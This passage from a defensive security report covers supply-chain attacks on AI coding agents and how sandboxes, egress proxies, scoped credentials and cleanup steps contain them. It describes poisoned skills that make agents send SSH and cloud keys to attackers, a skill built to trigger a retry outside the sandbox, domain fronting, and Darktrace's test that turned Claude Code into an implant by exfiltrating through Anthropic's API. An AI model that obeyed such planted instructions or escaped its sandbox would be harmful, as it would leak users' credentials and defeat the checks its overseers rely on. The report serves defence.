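A signature lets the user check that a new version of a component comes from the same publisher, but it can't replace a pin, because the publisher can also sign versions the user hasn't reviewed. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 with the same key, and both signatures would have been valid. A signature helps most when an outsider tampers with a component on its way to the user. If the attacker who altered the Claude Code extension got in through Cursor's marketplace, as seems likely,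 a check against a key that only Anthropic held could have exposed the change. If the marketplace signs components itself, someone who controls the marketplace can sign malware too.

Missing provenance can expose a malicious release published with a stolen token, as with Nx. A malicious release built in the project's own workflow, as with TanStack, still gets provenance, so this check misses it. An attacker can also build malware from a repository they own and get provenance that accurately names that repository.

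Molecule AI, which offers a platform for agents, plans to combine signatures with pinning for MCP tools. Authors would sign each tool's name, description and input format, and the platform would check the signature against the author's published key. It would also store a hash of this definition and refuse to connect if the definition had changed since the last verified session. The stored hash would catch a rug pull, but the signature would not, because the author makes the malicious change and can sign it. Both checks cover only the tool's definition, not its code. Until the feature exists, Molecule AI tells users to inspect each plugin's author, version and starting file themselves.

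### Agent Plugins 1.0

On 6 August 2026, a group of companies published a common format for packaging skills and MCP servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as its partners, and says Google joined the same day. The format lets developers build one plugin for all compatible agents instead of rearranging the same skills and servers for each one, as they had been doing.

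A plugin in this format is a folder identified by a file called plugin.json. According to ITmedia's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」*, that file needs essentially two lines, one for the format's version and one for the plugin's name. Skills must go in one fixed subfolder, and MCP servers must be listed in mcp.json. Extras for a particular agent, such as hooks, go in separate folders named after that agent's maker.

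The fixed layout makes review a little easier because a reviewer knows where to look. The mcp.json file also specifies how the agent connects to each server, so the reviewer can tell local servers, whose code the team may be able to pin, from remote ones. But the format guarantees only that compatible agents can find and load the parts consistently. The project's website, Agent Plugins, says that distribution, installation and permissions "remain under each client's control", where the client is the agent program. Fetching the right commit is part of installation, so an agent could follow the format and still have the Plugin4Shell flaw.

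Some engineers worry that a compromised plugin could now spread through several agents at once, according to Pplware's *Um padrão para todos os agentes de IA*. The concern is reasonable, since attackers no longer have to adapt a poisoned plugin to each agent. But one review and one approved commit could also serve all of a user's agents, provided that each agent checks that it received that commit.

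## Limiting what a component can reach

Vetting can miss a poisoned component, and pinning then keeps agents on the poisoned version. Containment limits the damage by restricting which files a component can open, which network addresses it can contact and which accounts it can use. These restrictions hold even if the model follows a hostile instruction or never sees the hostile code.

### What coding agents restrict by default

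Several coding agents include a sandbox for the commands the model runs. The table gives their defaults, as described between May and August 2026 in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, and Cursor's *Terminal integration* and related guides.

| Agent | When the sandbox is on | What commands can read | What commands can change | Network |
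| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Once the user turns it on | Almost the whole computer | The project folder | Asks about each new domain |
| Codex | By default | The whole disk, unless the user restricts it | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | By default, for most commands | The whole disk in May, since adjustable | The project and temporary folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI on a Mac | Once the user turns it on | Most files | The project folder | Open |

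These defaults would stop a hostile command from wiping the user's documents, but most attackers in the ten cases wanted to read files. On a Mac with Gemini CLI's sandbox on, a command could still open the SSH folder and send its contents anywhere. Codex's defaults protect better against theft, because a command that reads a key can't send it out until the user approves a connection.

Claude Code users can close off the home folder with a few lines in the project's settings file, as in this example from Anthropic:

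```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot stands for the project folder. These lines restrict only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the user has to deny the same folders in those rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

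Claude Code also merges the lists from all its settings files, and an entry that allows reading overrides one that denies it. A hostile project could therefore include a settings file that restores access to the SSH folder. Administrators can prevent this by making Claude Code accept such exceptions only from centrally managed settings.

OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a similar profile for Codex, which blocks the whole disk except the project and the files that common tools need.

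### Containers and virtual machines

A command sandbox doesn't restrict components that run as separate programs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine even when Claude Code's command sandbox is on. Codex's permission profiles don't cover MCP servers either. A server like postmark-mcp, or a hook in a poisoned plugin, would still have all the user's permissions.

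To restrict these programs, the user has to put the whole agent inside the boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, offered as a trial version, can do this, and it can also enclose a single MCP server. A container gives the agent its own files and programs, and the agent sees only the folders that the user attaches. The container still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the agent more strongly.

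The files and logins a poisoned component can reach inside its sandbox matter more than whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. None of the ten attacks relied on breaking out of a container. The attackers used what was already within reach, so a container with the user's home folder mounted would have protected very little.

Some set-ups also leave a component a way to escape its container. Docker, a common program for running containers, accepts commands through a file called a socket, and Anthropic warns that a process with access to this socket effectively controls the host computer. Yet Google tells people who run Gemini CLI's sandbox from inside a container to share the socket with that container.

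The boundary also has to be in place before anyone installs the component, because the Tensorlake worm ran at installation, outside the isolated environments that the company sells.

An attack can also escape the container through the project's files. An agent that edits a project needs permission to change it, so a poisoned component can plant code in a build script that the developer later runs on the laptop. It could also add a hook to the agent's settings, and the hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the agent started. Codex makes its settings folder read-only, and Anthropic's runtime protects several similar files. Neither list of protected files includes AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so developers should check those files for changes before starting an agent outside the container.

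### Control over outgoing traffic

Egress control determines which outside addresses a process may contact. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each address against an allowlist. Codex has an optional proxy that does the same. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An allowlist of network destinations would have interrupted several of the attacks. The Paperclip skills fetched their infostealer from the attacker's domain, and the agent-framework stealer sent the data it stole to a public web service that few projects need.

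It would have done less against the Nx attacker, who sent the stolen data through GitHub, which many developers have to allow. The proxy in Claude Code can read the name of the site a program requests but not the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish an upload of code from an upload of SSH keys. A program may also be able to name an allowed site to the proxy and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting. A company can catch both the stolen keys and the domain fronting with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that takes more work to set up.

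Stolen data can also leave through the model provider's address. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a lab test by the security company Darktrace. The researchers had already compromised a machine and taken its Claude credentials. They gave Claude Code nine jobs through text files stored on Anthropic's platform. The agent found a password on the simulated company network, worked out which account it belonged to, and downloaded a 1 GB file. It then uploaded the file to Anthropic's file storage in three pieces.

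All the jobs and results travelled through api.anthropic.com, which Claude Code has to contact to work. Darktrace has not seen criminals use this method and tested it on only one platform, but OpenAI has a similar upload service. A poisoned skill might steal data the same way by including a key to the attacker's own account. Darktrace recommends watching for unusual behaviour, such as an agent sending far more data than usual.

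postmark-mcp sent its copies of emails through Postmark itself, so blocking them would have required a proxy that read each request and rejected unexpected recipients. Anthropic lists checking requests at a proxy among its options for high-security deployments.

### Confirmation prompts

Confirmation prompts let a person block an action, but people stop reading them when they appear too often, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A developer who has approved fifty harmless test runs in a morning is unlikely to study the next request.

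A sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex can run routine commands inside the boundary without asking, and needs approval only to go beyond it. Codex can also send those approval requests to a second model, which checks them for data theft, attempts to find credentials, and destructive actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But the second model doesn't check actions that the sandbox allows, so it would not detect a component that tampered with the project's own code.

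Approval prompts can also lack the information a person needs. Codex always asks before using an MCP tool that its author has marked as destructive, but a malicious author can leave out the mark. In Claude Code, when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. A poisoned skill could be written to cause such a failure and supply a plausible reason for the retry. Users can turn off the option to retry outside the sandbox.

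Approval prompts are best reserved for rare actions with serious consequences, such as contacting a new address, changing the agent's settings, deleting cloud resources or publishing a release. The prompt should show the full action, including the address or the files affected.

### Separate accounts

Operating systems can stop one user from reading another's private files, so a developer can run the agent under a second account that has access only to the project. The new account's home folder contains no SSH keys or browser logins. Codex's stronger sandbox for Windows uses a similar method, running commands under special accounts with few rights.

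The same approach works for online services. If an agent has its own GitHub account with access to one repository, a poisoned component can't use the agent's login to change the developer's other projects. The service's logs also show which actions came from the agent.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Agents often don't need the credentials on the machine where they run. Docker says its product for running agents in small virtual machines leaves out the user's personal settings, including the Cursor folder that can hold credentials for connected services.

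When an agent needs a credential, limiting its scope limits what a thief can do with it. A thief can't use a token that only reads one repository to publish a package or open a company's other projects. Short-lived credentials also reduce the risk, because a stolen token stops working when it expires. But a thief with automated tools can do a lot in an hour, so short-lived credentials need a narrow scope too.

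Codex's cloud service makes credentials available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. This would protect them from a poisoned skill but not from a package like Tensorlake's, because packages are installed during preparation, when the credentials are present and the network is open.

The agent can also use an account without holding the key. It sends its request to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service. Anthropic's cloud sessions work this way with GitHub. The proxy holds the user's token, and the agent gets a more limited credential for the repository.

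A poisoned component can still act through the proxy while the agent is running, so the account the proxy uses also needs narrow permissions. If postmark-mcp had used such a proxy, it would never have held the customer's Postmark token, but it could still have copied the emails.

### Build machines that can request tokens

The agent-framework stealer tried to request new cloud tokens as well as copying stored secrets. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential".

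He means that an attacker who controls the machine has the same access as one who steals a key. Replacing the stored passwords doesn't remove the machine's right to request tokens, so malware still running on it can get another.

Teams can limit which jobs can request deployment tokens. A job that installs packages and runs tests rarely needs to deploy anything, so it shouldn't be one of them. Red Hat recommends giving workflows read-only permissions by default and granting more only to the jobs that need it. A poisoned package in the test job could still tamper with the software passed to the release job, but it couldn't log in to the company's cloud account.

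Paulsen also advises teams to install packages from an internal collection of approved versions and to delete each build machine after its job, which removes malware that would otherwise still be there for the next job. He recommends blocking outgoing connections to any address that isn't on an approved list.

### Preventing deletion

A read-only mount lets an agent read a folder but not change or delete anything in it. Gemini CLI's sandbox mounts any extra folders a user adds as read-only by default. In Codex, write access includes permission to delete, so an agent that can edit a project can also delete its files. Codex limits the damage by making the .git folder, which holds the project's saved history, read-only, but a developer could still lose any work since the last commit.

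Many online services let an administrator grant permission to create and read data but not delete it. The Amazon Q prompt contained instructions for the assistant to delete cloud resources through the developer's login, so a login without deletion rights would have protected those resources. An agent that can overwrite a file can still destroy its contents, so the service should also keep earlier versions that the agent cannot remove.

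Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. A backup drive that stays plugged in is exposed to any program that can write to it, and a synchronised folder may copy the deletions too. It is safer for a separate machine to fetch the backups, using credentials that the agent's machine doesn't have, and to keep several dated copies. The team should also restore a backup occasionally to check that it works.

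### The same skill on two machines

Red Hat's poisoned configuration skill shows how these limits work together. Suppose a developer runs it on an ordinary laptop with no sandbox and then in a container, and the model obeys the skill both times. The container includes the project folder but no home folder. Its one token can change only this project's GitHub repository and expires after an hour. A proxy allows connections only to GitHub, the model provider and an internal, read-only package collection.

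| Step | Unprotected laptop | Container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks for a configuration check | The agent reads the project's configuration file | The same |
| The skill asks for the Amazon keys and GitHub login | The agent opens both files | The files don't exist |
| The skill asks the agent to send the contents out | The request reaches the attacker | The proxy refuses the address and can log the attempt |
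| What the attacker gets | Access to the developer's cloud and GitHub accounts | Nothing |
| What the user sees | A correct report | A correct report, possibly with an error |

An attacker who expected the container could adapt the skill to make the agent copy the project's source code and token to the attacker's own GitHub account, which the proxy would allow. The attacker would then have the code and could change the repository until the token expired. This would be a serious loss for a company with private code, but the developer's cloud account, SSH keys and other repositories would remain safe.

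Keeping the token out of the container and blocking the container's access to GitHub would close this route, and the developer could upload finished work from outside it. The container could still reach the model provider's address, as in Darktrace's test.

A skill doesn't have to declare what access it needs, so it is hard to know in advance how tight the limits can be. Li and colleagues point out that, as a result, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is adequate. A practical approach is to allow only the project folder and the model provider's address at first, and to add access only when a legitimate task fails without it.

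### Cleaning up after an infection

Revoking stolen tokens comes late in the following order, because malware like the Tensorlake worm may respond by deleting files.

1. Isolate the machine. Disconnect it from all networks. Don't start Python, an agent or a code editor on it, because several of the attacks ran at those moments.
2. Stop the malware before revoking anything. Remove any background monitor, or switch the machine off, since a monitor might treat a failed connection as a revoked token. A specialist can examine the disk later.
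3. Rebuild the machine from a clean installation. Restore documents from a backup, but don't copy back agent settings, hooks or start-up files without reading them.
4. Rotate the credentials, which means replacing each one and revoking the old one. Include everything the component could have read, starting with credentials that can publish software or control cloud accounts. Mishcon de Reya advises doing this from a machine known to be clean. If one is available, start as soon as the infected machine is off, but keep the new credentials off that machine until it has a clean installation.
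5. Cancel sessions and tokens already issued. A new password doesn't necessarily end an existing login or cancel a cloud token. Sign out of all sessions, and review which machines and workflows may request tokens.
6. Check the accounts for changes. Look for unfamiliar SSH keys, repositories, package releases and workflow edits. An attacker may have used the stolen credentials before anyone replaced them.
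7. Remove the remaining copies. A registry's takedown stops new downloads but leaves the component on other laptops and in package caches, internal collections, saved container images and copied repositories. Check each project for altered settings and instruction files, because opening an infected project on the rebuilt machine could start the malware again.
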